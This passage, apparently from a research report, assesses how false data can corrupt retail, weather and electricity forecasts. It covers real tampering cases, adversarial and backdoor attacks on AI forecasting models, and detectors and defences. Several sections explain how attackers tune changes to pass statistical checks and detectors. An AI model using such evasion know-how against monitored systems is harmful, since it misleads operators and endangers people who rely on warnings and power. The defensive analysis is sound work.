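Bray and colleagues measured one cause of the bullwhip effect in the Chinese chain. Its warehouse filled orders first come, first served, so a store that exaggerated its order would only receive goods it didn't want, but ordering early did help. The warehouse filled 95 per cent of orders for a product in normal times but only 36 per cent when its stock of the product was in the lowest tenth. When stock was that low, the chance that a store would order the product on a given day rose from 9.6 to 12.8 per cent. Bray and colleagues compare this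 to a bank run and estimate that it accounts for about a tenth of the chain's bullwhip effect.

The computer's formula didn't use the warehouse stock level, but staff could see it in their spreadsheets, so the runs probably came from the changes they made by hand. An attacker who falsely lowered the stock level might therefore start a run without altering any forecast, and human review could then make the error worse.

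### When ordering systems stopped in 2025

In the best-known attacks on retailers' stock in 2025, criminals broke into company networks, and the companies then shut down or lost access to the systems they used to order and move goods. These were availability attacks in NIST's terms and did not involve false forecasts.

The British supermarket Co-op restricted its systems to contain a cyber attack. Retail Gazette's *Co-op reroutes stock to rural stores amid cyber attack disruptions* reported that Co-op had problems with the electronic link it uses to exchange orders with suppliers, and that it asked some suppliers to cancel deliveries. SC Magazine UK's *Co-op Stores Hit by Cyber-Attack Related Supply Delays* reported that some deliveries ran at less than 20 per cent of capacity. Co-op (2026) estimates that the attack cost it £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit.

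After a cyber attack, Marks & Spencer had too little stock and then too much. S&P Global's *Retailers cyber attack recovery is slowed by logistical scale and complexity* (2025) reported that the company had to use manual processes, which increased waste and delivery costs. Its online clothing shop closed for weeks, and the company later had to cut prices to clear out-of-season clothes. Annual operating profit from fashion, home and beauty fell from £478.0 million to £213.4 million, according to Marks & Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026). The company recorded £131.3 million in costs related to the attack and received £100 million from insurance.

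Grantham-Philips (2025) reported in *Cyberattack on Whole Foods supplier that left store shelves bare* that a cyberattack on the US wholesaler UNFI left shelves empty at Whole Foods. Cybersecurity Dive later reported that UNFI had restored its electronic ordering and invoicing.

These cases show how much retailers depend on their ordering systems, but not that anyone can profit from falsifying a forecast. An outage is obvious within hours, and staff can start ordering by hand. A false forecast would usually do less damage each day but could last much longer. An outage can also distort later forecasts by accident, because sales during it reflect empty shelves rather than demand. A retailer that leaves those weeks in its records may order too little at the same time the next year.

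### Shortages that threaten health

Most stock errors only cost money. A shortage becomes dangerous when people need the product urgently, can't use a substitute and can't get it anywhere else. Blood and some medicines meet all three conditions. Hospitals can't build up a large reserve of platelets, the blood cells that help stop bleeding, because donated platelets last only about a week. Ordering too few could delay treatment, and ordering too many wastes donations.

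None of the experiments above involved medicines or blood, so they can't show how likely such a shortage is. Existing stocks would often give people time to correct an error. Lee and colleagues reported that drug makers, distributors and pharmacies could together hold more than 100 days' supply. A false forecast that lasted a few days would be unlikely to exhaust stocks that large, but the figure dates from 1997 and is an overall average, so it doesn't show how much of any one drug is in stock.

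The cyber attack on Co-op provides some real evidence of the effects on food supply. Co-op runs the only large shop in many Scottish island communities, including Islay. BBC's *'Get the people fed' say islanders hit by Co-op cyber attack* reported that the shelves there for chilled meat, fruit and vegetables were almost completely bare after more than a week without a full delivery. Nobody was starving, but STV News' *My son had to send me shopping from England* reported that a disabled 80-year-old woman had to rely on food her son posted from the south of England.

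Co-op responded by doubling or tripling the stock it sent to 32 remote shops. A false forecast is unlikely to cut deliveries as sharply as that outage did, and island shop staff would soon notice gaps on the shelves. But they would need a way to overrule the computer, and one Islay businessman complained that "no one can make a bloomin' decision to send food over".

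## Recorded tampering and which domains are most exposed

Researchers ran nearly all the attacks described so far on their own computers. Recorded cases outside the laboratory are fewer and much cruder. In the clearest of them, someone interfered with an instrument because a payment depended on its readings.

### The airport thermometer in Paris

On the evening of 6 April 2026, the temperature reading at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport rose by about 4°C in 12 minutes, to 22.5°C, and then fell back to normal, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Polymarket* (2026). The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports a similar jump on 15 April. After peaking at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and dropping to 16.9°C, the reading jumped to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.

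Polymarket, an American betting platform, ran daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris and settled them on this station's readings. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winnings of $14,000 on the first day and $20,000 on the second. Euronews (2026) gives almost €30,000 for the first day alone, which looks like the total for both days. Reports differ on whether one person made both bets, but DL News found that several of the winning accounts were new.

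The spikes came late in the day, when most people would have assumed the temperature had already peaked, so bets against the expected result were very cheap. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reports that Bubblemaps, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, found a trader who placed such a bet shortly before the second spike and made 180 times the stake.

A daily maximum is also unusually easy to fake. The second spike lasted minutes but raised the day's maximum by 3.1 degrees. If the contract had used the day's average, a reading 5 degrees too high for 20 minutes would have raised that average by only 0.07 degrees (5 × 20 ÷ 1,440).

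Traders used forecasts to decide what to bet on, but the contract paid directly on a thermometer reading, with no model, second source or forecaster involved, so someone could win these bets by falsifying the reading without corrupting a forecast. The same false reading would have affected a weather forecast much less. In the earlier data assimilation example, where a thermometer had a weight of 0.2, a reading 5 degrees too high would raise the estimate by 1 degree, and readings from nearby stations would bring it back down.

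None of those other stations recorded a similar jump, which helped to expose the spikes. A mass of warm air would have reached several of them. Humidity at the airport also fell abruptly on 15 April. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so heating air from 16.9 to 21.9°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60 to 44 per cent. The drop is consistent with a heater held near the instrument. A warm, dry wind could have the same effect, but it would have affected other stations too.

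Amateurs and outside experts raised the alarm. Members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, noticed the first spike that evening. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport, also reported the readings to Météo-France, the national weather service. After its technicians inspected the station, Météo-France complained to the airport police, citing the sensor data and "physical findings" on one of its instruments. Some Infoclimat members suggested that someone had used a hairdryer, but investigators haven't confirmed the method.

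The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to OFAC, France's office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. In July, ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, mainly because the site has no licence in France. It also criticised the site for not checking users' identities, which makes suspicious winners harder to trace. Polymarket said that month that it was talking to the cybercrime unit. No arrest or charge appears to have become public since. The offence named in Météo-France's complaint carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

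Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April. It didn't reverse the payouts, ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reports, and critics pointed out that the contracts still depended on a single source. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the readings from Charles de Gaulle. Hallali warned that errors in them can be dangerous, so tampering just to win a bet could have put passengers at risk.

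### Blocked rain gauges in Colorado

Tampering is still only suspected in the Paris case, but an American case ended in prison sentences. A US government insurance programme pays farmers when less rain falls than usual. Between July 2016 and June 2017, two farmers in southeastern Colorado and others working with them stopped rain gauges from collecting rain, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado (*Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*). They covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires and tipped over the buckets inside. Some of the gauges belonged to NOAA.

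Both farmers pleaded guilty. One received two months in prison and the other six, and together they had to pay $3.1 million in restitution. They also agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle civil claims, including a lawsuit that a whistleblower filed on the government's behalf.

The whistleblower sued in 2020, three years after the tampering ended, whereas the first Paris spike raised suspicion within hours. Missing rain is harder to notice than a sudden jump in temperature. Showers often soak one farm and miss the next, so a dry gauge near a wet one doesn't look strange.

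Tampering with instruments is the weak point of insurance that pays automatically on measured weather. The aid programme in Bangladesh paid only if two separate forecasts agreed. A policy tied to one gauge has no such check, and the person who gains from a false reading may live near it.

### Wind farms that overstated their output

The British wind farms described at the start sent false forecasts to the grid operator, which bases the payments it makes to farms for switching off on how much each farm predicted it would generate.

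A small overstatement can lead to a large overpayment. Suppose a farm can produce 100 megawatt-hours (MWh), the lines have room for 90, and the operator pays £70 for each MWh the farm gives up. An honest farm gives up 10 MWh and receives £700. If the farm claims that it would have produced 120 MWh, which is 20 per cent too high, the operator pays for 30 MWh, or £2,100, three times the correct amount.

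Energy Voice reports that Bloomberg journalists found the pattern by analysing 30 million market records. According to AGCC's *Ofgem opens investigation into windfarm behaviour*, 27 of the 121 wind farms the journalists studied overstated their output by at least 20 per cent. Energy Live News (2024) puts the cost to customers at nearly £51 million since 2018, or roughly £8 million a year, which is too little for any household to notice on its bill.

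Ofgem, the British energy regulator, opened an investigation on the day the story appeared in February 2024 and asked the grid operator to look into the claims. It later announced that two of the wind farms Bloomberg had examined would make payments, £5.53 million from Dorenell and £33.14 million from Beatrice. Bloomberg's analysis had found that Dorenell overstated its forecasts by about 26 per cent over five and a half years (Energy Voice) and Beatrice by 6 to 10 per cent over 11 months (Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules*).

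However, both farms paid for charging too much to reduce their output, a separate breach, so the payments don't establish that either farm deliberately falsified a forecast. The outcome of the investigation into the forecasts is less clear. Angus MacNeil, who chaired the House of Commons energy committee at the time, complained that nobody was checking the wind farms' figures. If he was right, that would help explain why the pattern lasted for years even though journalists could analyse the data.

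### Jammed balloons and hacked websites

Weather balloons measure wind by tracking their position with satellite navigation. Jamming the signal leaves a gap in the data, while spoofing, which means sending a false signal, can produce a wrong measurement. If a false signal adds 10 metres per second to a balloon's apparent drift, the measured wind will be 10 metres per second too strong. Aircraft that calculate wind from their own movement face a similar problem.

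Vaisala, which makes instruments for weather balloons, has advertised a webinar on protecting them from "hybrid threats" (Vaisala's *Safe & sound weather data*). One of the speakers researches satellite-navigation interference. The webinar is marketing, so it is weak evidence of how often such interference happens. Most interference probably targets drones, missiles or aircraft, so any damage to weather data would be a side effect.

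In November 2014 NOAA confirmed that attackers had compromised four of its websites. The agency interrupted some satellite data services while it dealt with the attack, but said it had kept delivering forecasts. No public evidence suggests that the attackers altered any observations, so this attack, like those on British retailers in 2025, appears to have affected the supply of data rather than its accuracy.

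*The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* (2026), an article by four weather and climate researchers in MIT Technology Review, presents the Paris case as the mildest of three threats. The other two are that a group of traders might distort forecasts of wind and solar output to move electricity prices, and that a hostile state might trigger or suppress a disaster warning. The article gives no example of either. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) also describes data corruption as a possible military strategy.

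The lack of recorded cases is only mildly reassuring. A 5-degree jump at one station is easy to see, but according to the MIT Technology Review article, existing checks would struggle to detect small, plausible changes to many stations at once. Investigators are more likely to catch clumsy attackers, so the recorded cases probably make real attackers look less capable than they are. But these cases also show that attackers often don't need much skill, since none of the people involved needed to know anything about a forecasting model.

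### Comparing the three domains

The table compares how exposed electricity, weather warnings and sales are to false data. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above and the experiments in earlier sections.

| | Electricity | Weather warnings | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness of inputs to outsiders | Low, except where companies report their own plans | High for single instruments, low for satellites | High |
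| Independent sources | Several | Many in rich countries, few in some poor ones | Few |
| Attacker's gain | High and repeatable | Low from warnings, higher from bets and insurance | Usually low |
| Automation | Partial | Low | High |
| Time to correct | Minutes to hours | Days for a distant hurricane, none for one close to land | Days to weeks |
| Worst credible harm | Power cuts on small or restarting grids | Many deaths | Local shortages, possibly of medicine or blood |

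**Openness.** Anyone can add to sales data by placing orders or visiting a web page. An outsider would normally have to break into a supplier's or operator's systems to change a load forecast. Power companies don't need to break in, because they report their own expected output. Weather instruments often stand unattended outdoors, as the Colorado gauges did, but one gauge has almost no influence on a global forecast.

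Retailers have fewer independent sources to check their data against than grid operators or weather services do. New England's grid operator compares three weather services and measures real demand all day. Weather services have tens of millions of observations and usually several models, although two of ECMWF's main models share a starting grid. A retailer's records are often the only complete account of what it sold, and it can check them only against its takings and stock.

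The advantage of weather services may be shrinking in the United States. The Guardian's *Trump cuts to weather data may make forecasts less reliable, experts warn* (2026) reports that staff cuts have forced the National Weather Service to launch fewer balloons, though a spokesperson said the service still collects a great deal of data. With fewer observations, those that remain have more influence on the forecast. In the earlier temperature example, if fewer balloons raised the typical error of the background forecast from 1 to 1.2 degrees, the thermometer's weight would rise from 0.20 to 0.26. A reading falsified by one degree would then shift the estimate by 0.26 degrees instead of 0.20.

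**Gain.** Electricity markets pay out every day, so someone who profits from a small forecast error can do so repeatedly, as the British figures suggest. Hardly anyone earns money directly from a false hurricane warning, so the likely attackers are mainly hostile states and people with a grudge. People can profit from the weather through bets and insurance, but so far those involved have found it easier to falsify the measurement than the forecast. In sales, a rival who causes a shop to run out of shampoo gains only the customers who switch to the rival's shop. The main exception is buyers who exaggerate their orders during a shortage.

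Domains differ in how automatically they act on forecasts. Staff at the Chinese supermarket chain accepted about 90 per cent of the computer's orders. New England's load forecast passes through a forecaster and a second reviewer, but software does most of the scheduling that follows. Forecasters and officials decide on hurricane warnings and evacuations themselves. Aid that a forecast releases automatically is closer to the supermarket case.

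How exposed a domain is depends partly on how much time there is to correct a false forecast. Operators can see from meters within minutes that electricity demand differs from the forecast, but a slow power station may take hours to start. Forecasters have days to correct an error about a distant hurricane, but a correction comes too late if the storm will arrive before people can evacuate. False sales records can go unnoticed for weeks if they look like a gradual decline in demand, but once a shop notices, it can usually correct the error with its next order.

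**Harm.** People died in the evacuation before Hurricane Rita, and many more could die in a city that received no warning of a storm. A false load forecast would mostly raise bills on a large grid, so the table lists power cuts only for grids that are small or restarting. Most errors in sales forecasts only waste money, and no experiment or recorded case links a shortage of medicine or blood to a false forecast.

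### The easiest target and the most harmful one

Sales forecasts are the easiest to manipulate. Outsiders can influence the data without breaking into anything, retailers have few independent figures to compare it with, and computers place or recommend most orders. This ranking is based on access and weak checks, not on a count of attacks. In the cases described here, only buyers who exaggerated their orders profited from a false sales forecast.

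A successful attack on weather warnings would do the most harm, but they are also the hardest of the three to corrupt, at least in countries with several models and experienced forecasters. Electricity forecasts fall between weather and sales in both potential harm and difficulty. They are probably the most likely to attract attempts, though, because the reward is large, comes in cash and can recur every day.

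Risk can vary more within a domain than between domains. A country that relies on one imported weather model is easier to mislead than the United States, and it may also have fewer shelters and ambulances when a warning fails. An island grid with one weather supplier and little reserve capacity is at greater risk than New England's grid.

Removing human review would change the ranking, because people do far more checking in some domains than in others. An attack succeeds only if the attacker can alter the data, the automatic checks miss the change and the people miss it too:

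chance of success = chance of altering the data × chance that software misses it × chance that people miss it

Suppose people catch 90 per cent of false hurricane forecasts, 50 per cent of false load forecasts and 10 per cent of false stock orders. Without those people, none would be caught. An attack would then be 10 times as likely to succeed on hurricane warnings, twice as likely on load forecasts and only 1.1 times as likely on stock orders. Nobody has measured these catch rates, but their order is plausible given how much people do in each domain now.

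Sales forecasts would probably remain the easiest target because retailers have so little protection to give up. Weather warnings, where tampering could do the most harm, would be much less protected and could overtake electricity as the second easiest. A grid's meters would still reveal a false load forecast within hours, and software can respond to the readings without human judgement. Software could also check satellite images for a hurricane that already exists, but no measurement today can confirm or rule out a storm that hasn't formed.

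The early orders by staff at the Chinese supermarket chain suggest that people aren't always a safeguard. But automatic comparison can't simply replace forecasters. A rule that held back warnings until the AI and physics-based models agreed would have delayed a warning to Florida for days as Hurricane Isaias approached.

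## Detecting altered inputs

Software can compare incoming data with physical limits, the recent past of the same series and independent sources. An air temperature of 200 degrees is impossible. A rise of 5 degrees in 12 minutes is possible but hard to believe when no nearby station records it, as in the Paris case. A comparison can expose a false value only if the alteration is large relative to the ordinary variation in the reference data.

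### How weather services screen observations

The simplest check discards impossible values. *FuXiWeather2* rejects satellite readings outside 50 to 350 kelvin (−223 to 77°C). *Huracan* (2025), another AI system that works from observations, uses limits of 100 and 400 kelvin and also drops readings flagged as bad quality. These limits catch errors from broken instruments, but an attacker can easily stay inside them.

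A stricter check compares each observation with the background, the short-range forecast for the same place. In the earlier example, the background was 20°C with a typical error of 1 degree, and the thermometer's typical error was 2 degrees. If the errors are independent, the typical gap between reading and background is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 degrees. A service that rejects gaps of more than four times that size would accept readings from about 11 to 29°C. A false reading of 28°C would pass and raise the estimate by 1.6 degrees.

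Tightening the limit can remove observations that would correct the background, because they are among those that disagree with it most. *LO-SDA* (2025), a research system, drops any observation that differs from the ERA5 reanalysis by more than 0.05 standard deviations of the normal climate. If the standard deviation for temperature is 10 degrees, the limit is half a degree. This works on data from 2017, but a live service couldn't use ERA5 this way because it appears too late.

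Services also compare each station with its neighbours, which works unless the attacker alters the whole group. Instead of rejecting a suspicious observation, they can give it less weight the further it is from the expected value. In one common scheme, an observation's influence on the estimate stops increasing once this gap passes a set size. If that size is 4 degrees, a reading 40 degrees too high shifts the estimate no more than one 4 degrees too high.

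FuXiWeather2 checks each observation against the average and spread of similar observations in one of three latitude bands, rather than against a background. It rejects satellite readings more than six standard deviations from the average, and other observations more than four. An ordinary standard deviation would work badly in small groups because an extreme value inflates the spread used to judge it. Among ten readings, for example, none can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however wrong it is. FuXiWeather2 therefore uses a "bi-weight" calculation that gives extreme values little influence.

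Temperatures still vary widely across a whole band of latitude. If their standard deviation is 10 degrees, the four-deviation limit accepts readings up to 40 degrees from the average, while the attack on GenCast needed typical changes of at most 0.07 degrees. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) conclude that checks designed for natural errors can't detect changes this subtle.

### Checks on grid and load data

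Grid operators can test their meter readings against each other, because the physics of the network links them. Suppose one line brings 100 MW into a substation and two others carry away 60 and 40 MW. If someone changes the 60 to 70, the figures no longer add up. The operator's software finds the state of the network that best fits all the readings, then adds up the remaining differences:

J = sum of (reading − fitted value)² ÷ (typical meter error)²

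An alarm goes off if J is too large to be plausibly explained by random meter errors. But an attacker who changes both the 60 to 70 and the 100 to 110 keeps the figures consistent. J stays the same whenever the attacker changes the readings by exactly the amounts that a real change in the network's state would.

In *GenAI-FDIA*, Razzaque and Hira (2026) describe a 14-bus test grid where 13 unknown values determine 54 readings. Of the 54 independent ways to alter the readings, only 13 therefore leave J unchanged. They trained 20 generative AI models to produce false readings for this grid, and every model's output passed the check at least 86.6 per cent of the time. False readings passed less often when the attacker knew less about the grid's layout. On a 30-bus grid, a mistake in rescaling the data cut the pass rate from about 55 to under 2 per cent, and correcting it raised the rate to 100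 per cent.

A check on past electricity demand has to compare the records with the demand expected from the temperature and calendar, because no physical law fixes how much people use. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) cites a 2018 cyberattack on a large US supplier of load forecasts. Its method of fitting a forecasting model limits the influence of records that don't match the rest. This helps against scattered false records, but if most of the records for hot days were false, the accurate ones would look like outliers.

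### The variance test

Imgrund and colleagues asked whether a better statistical test could detect their attack on GenCast. They assumed that errors in the starting grid are random, with a known variance σ², and that the attack adds noise with variance ε², raising the total variance to σ² + ε². A chi-square test checks whether the variance exceeds σ². For each target, they used the smallest attack that produced an extreme forecast. The table shows the chance of detection, with two older attacks for comparison.

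| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The paper doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which is needed to interpret these figures. A detection rate of 3 per cent would be worthless if clean data set off the alarm just as often. But added noise can only make an alarm more likely, so if the same threshold applied throughout, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.2 per cent. The test was therefore strict, and a looser one would catch more attacks.

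As a simplified calculation, suppose the test covers the five million values in one grid and all their errors are independent. On clean data, the measured variance would typically differ from the true variance by 0.063 per cent (√(2 ÷ 5,000,000)). The attack needed about 0.08 per cent more noise to produce an extreme wind forecast. If that figure is the rise in total noise, as the attack's code suggests, the variance rises by about twice as much, 0.16 per cent, which is 2.5 times the typical random difference.

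| False alarms on clean data | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 81% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 29% |
| 0.0005% | 3% |

On these assumptions, the test is much more useful than one would expect from the published 3 per cent, but the assumptions are generous. Errors at neighbouring points tend to be similar, so five million values carry far less information than five million independent ones. If they carried only as much as 50,000 independent values, a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would detect about 2 per cent of attacks. The test also requires the exact size of the normal errors, which varies from day to day and nobody knows precisely. Imgrund and colleagues themselves call the method infeasible in practice.

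### Looking for a pattern

The variance test does not use the location of the changes. In the calculation above, the attack changes each value by about 4 per cent of its normal error. A defender who knew the exact pattern could multiply each error by the change expected at that point and add up the results. Random errors would mostly cancel, and the attack's signal would be about 89 times the remaining noise (0.04 × √5,000,000), compared with 2.5 times in the variance test.

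The defender doesn't know what pattern of changes to look for, since it depends on the target and the day's weather. But an attack may have recognisable features, such as the large changes high in the atmosphere that Ueyama and colleagues found. Imgrund and colleagues suggest looking for physically impossible combinations of wind, temperature and pressure, because their attack did nothing to avoid them. Measurement errors also produce such combinations, and extreme weather is unusual too, so these tests would raise some false alarms.

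Deng and colleagues tested a pattern-based detector on their attack on GraphCast's cyclone forecasts. The detector learned the main patterns that account for 95 per cent of the variance in clean weather grids, then measured how badly those patterns reproduced a new grid. With a threshold that would flag 5 per cent of clean grids, it caught the attack on 3 of 10 storms. At 2 per cent it caught 1, and at 1 per cent it caught none. It caught an older, cruder attack every time.

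Deng and colleagues then used examples of their attack to give more weight to the variables that it disturbed most. Detection rose to 8 storms out of 10 at the 5 per cent threshold and 7 at the 2 per cent threshold, but stayed at zero at the strictest one. A pattern test therefore works much better when the defender has seen the attack. The test raised no false alarms on the clean grids, but with about ten of them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as a quarter. The attack allowed changes of up to three standard deviations, so the result doesn't show that a similar detector would detect the much smaller changes used against GenCast.

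### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an attacker alters one forecast in 10,000, and a detector catches 90 per cent of altered forecasts but wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. Out of a million forecasts, 100 are altered and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean forecasts. The share of alarms that are right is

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent. Requiring two detectors to agree helps a great deal if they make unrelated mistakes. Two such detectors, each as accurate as this one, would both flag 81 altered forecasts and about 100 clean ones, so 45 per cent of alarms would be right. Two detectors that both react to unusual weather would do much worse, because their mistakes would overlap.

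False alarms matter more when there are more forecasts. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, a grid operator that publishes two forecasts a day would get about seven false alarms a year, and a forecaster could investigate each one. A retailer with 100,000 product forecasts a day would get 1,000 false alarms a day.

The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026) reports that nobody has observed such attacks on working weather systems, but still recommends continuous monitoring for anomalies. The true rate may be far lower, which would make an even larger share of alarms false, although some attacks may have gone undetected.

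### Slow changes and running totals

An attacker can avoid a sudden jump by making a small change every day. A sequential test looks for this by adding up small deviations over time. The best-known version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which *Graph-Spectral Fusion of Wavelet Packets and Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Detection* (2026) writes as

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − ν)

Here Aₜ is the latest deviation, ν is an allowance for normal variation, and an alarm goes off when the total g passes a limit. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't hide a later attack.

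Suppose the daily gap between two temperature feeds varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and an attacker adds 0.5 degrees to one feed every day. A test that flags any single gap above 3 degrees would raise a false alarm about once every two years and take an average of about 160 days to flag the attack. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.25 and a limit of 8 has about the same false-alarm rate but flags the attack in about a month. If the attacker adds only 0.1 degrees, the CUSUM takes about nine months, but the attack shifts the forecast only a fifth as much.

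*Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) uses a separate total for each meter, so an alarm also shows operators which meter to check.

A sequential test can fail if its baseline is learned from the data being tested. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) combines a test of each series over time with a test of whether readings across the grid are consistent with each other. If an attacker introduces a false value slowly enough, the estimate of the normal trend follows it and the gap between them disappears. The test across the grid could still catch that attack, unless the attacker also changes several readings in a coordinated way. The supermarket monitor described earlier also missed a gradual decline, because the model had adjusted to it.

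Some detectors can distinguish false data from real but unexpected changes. *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) simulated the system that adjusts power stations' output from second to second. In 125 scenarios that combined an attack with sudden changes in demand, the detector found every attack within 2.4 seconds. Without an attack, the few false alarms came after 31.4 seconds, and the paper suggests using this delay to distinguish them from attacks. If an attacker waited half a minute after a real change in demand, the attack might be mistaken for a false alarm.

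### Attackers who know the detector

Tests against ordinary attacks are weak evidence of how well a detector will catch an attacker who designs changes to avoid it. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* tested such an attacker on one customer's hourly electricity use. The attacker knows the model, the detector and its threshold, and keeps increasing the change until the next step would set off the alarm.

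One detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses the data to two numbers and tries to rebuild the data from them. The rebuilding works badly on unfamiliar data. This detector raised four or five false alarms a month, and the attack increased the average forecast error from about 46 to 225 without triggering an alarm. The other detector measured how much the readings differed from earlier forecasts of them. It raised two or three false alarms a year and limited the error to 108. Both models had been trained on attacked data to make them more resistant.

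The simpler detector kept the total forecast error lower than the autoencoder did, and it raised far fewer false alarms. The operator's losses depend on that total error. The paper judges the autoencoder to be the better detector because each unit of change did less damage to the forecast, but the autoencoder also let the attacker make changes more than twice as large. The attacker in these tests knows the true outcomes in advance, which no real attacker would.

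*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* proposes a detector for pretrained models that accept inputs of any length. It splits the input into shorter series, for example the odd and even hours, and makes a forecast from each. Clean data should give similar forecasts, while an attack designed for the full series may affect the parts differently. In tests with three models and three energy datasets, the detector missed 0 to 8.7 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 0 to 7.2 per cent of clean inputs. Against three white-box attacks on TimesFM, it missed at most 1 per cent and wrongly flagged 3.9 per cent of clean inputs, or about one a day for a forecast made every hour.

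The paper also reports a test against an "adaptive" attack, which changed only 40 per cent of the readings. The detector missed 1.0 per cent of these attacks, with 5.8 per cent false alarms. The attacker didn't choose the changes to fool the detector. A real adaptive attacker would, by trying to move the forecasts from all parts of the input together. The detector mainly compares forecasts by their correlation, which stays the same if every forecast rises by 10 per cent, so an attack that raised the whole load forecast evenly might go undetected. The defender can vary how the input is split, but an attacker could look for changes that work across many splits.

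*TimeGuard* (2026) presents a defence against poisoned training data and tests it against a version of the BACKTIME backdoor redesigned to get past it. The defence still worked, apparently because the extra conditions on the redesigned attack made it harder to create an effective trigger. This is better evidence than a test against an unchanged attack, though another attacker might find a different way around the defence.

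### What a second model can and can't reveal

A weather service could run a physics-based model whenever its AI model predicts extreme weather. Imgrund and colleagues point out that this might expose an attack that adds a false storm to the forecast, but not one that hides a real storm, because the service wouldn't run the second model after a forecast of calm weather.

ECMWF and NOAA avoid part of this problem by running both AI and physics-based models every day. But comparing the forecasts could still miss a hidden storm. AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier than physics-based ones, so when an attack removes a storm from the AI forecast, the physics-based forecast may not show it yet either, and the two would agree.

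If two forecasts disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one or why. Before Hurricane Isaias reached Florida in October 2026, the two kinds of model disagreed for days without any attack. Models that share a starting grid may also agree when the data in it has been altered.

Comparing forecasts over several days can reveal attacks that a single day's comparison would miss. Suppose two weather services' temperature forecasts for a city each have a typical error of 2°F, and the errors are independent. The typical gap between them is 2.8°F, so an attack that lowers one by 4°F wouldn't look unusual on a single day. Over ten days, random errors would partly cancel, leaving an average gap of only about 0.9°F, so a steady gap of 4°F would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Comparing both forecasts with a third service's would show which had changed. Ten days of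 comparison would take too long to stop an attacker who needed only one bad forecast.

Forecasters could also investigate a suspicious storm by running the same AI model from another centre's starting grid. If the storm disappeared, the cause would be in the data rather than the model, although ordinary differences between the grids could also make it disappear. They could then leave out one satellite or group of stations at a time. If the storm disappeared only when a particular source was left out, engineers would know which one to inspect.

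## Making forecasts and decisions harder to move

Detectors will miss some altered inputs, so operators also need to limit the harm those inputs can do. Operators can make data harder to falsify, train models to react less to small changes in their inputs, and choose actions that still work tolerably when the forecast is wrong.

### Protecting the data

Cryptography can protect data in transit. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message, and the receiver uses a matching key to check it. If someone changes a temperature from 16.9 to 21.9°C on the way, the check fails. Each message also needs a time and a serial number, because otherwise an attacker could record yesterday's genuine readings and send them again today.

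A valid authentication code shows who sent a reading but doesn't show that the reading is true. A thermometer with a heater beside it would send false readings with valid codes. Authentication wouldn't have prevented the blocked rain gauges in Colorado, the suspected tampering in Paris or the wind farms' overstated output, because in each case the false figure came from the genuine source.

If the pipeline records where each value came from, when it arrived and who changed it afterwards, an operator who finds a bad source after an attack can trace every forecast that used its data. The operator can also remove that data from the training set, which matters if the attacker was poisoning the model.

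Combining forecasts from several suppliers works better if no single supplier can move the result far. Suppose three suppliers forecast 90, 91 and 92°F, and an attacker lowers the 92 to 72. The average falls from 91 to 84.3, but the median only falls from 91 to 90. An attacker who controls one supplier can't push the median outside the range of the other two.

The median is somewhat less accurate than the average on ordinary days. If the three suppliers' errors are independent and normally distributed, its typical error is about 16 per cent larger. An attacker who controls two suppliers, or one source that two of them share, can still move the median.

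An operator that weights suppliers by recent accuracy, as PJM does, could cap each supplier's weight. Without a cap, an attacker who controls one supplier could wait until it has the most weight before tampering with its forecasts.

### Training a model on attacked data

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss on honest data as small as possible. Adversarial training assumes that an attacker will alter every example as harmfully as the budget allows:

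minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, which the defender chooses to minimize the maximum that the attacker can reach. In practice, the training program attacks the current model, adjusts the weights to do better on the altered inputs, and repeats both steps on the adjusted model.

The weighted-sum model from earlier shows where the cost comes from. If the loss is the absolute error, the worst attack within the budget raises it from |error| to

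|error| + ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Adversarial training penalises large weights. It shrinks both weights that reflect quirks of the training data and weights that reflect real effects, such as people using more electricity on hot days.

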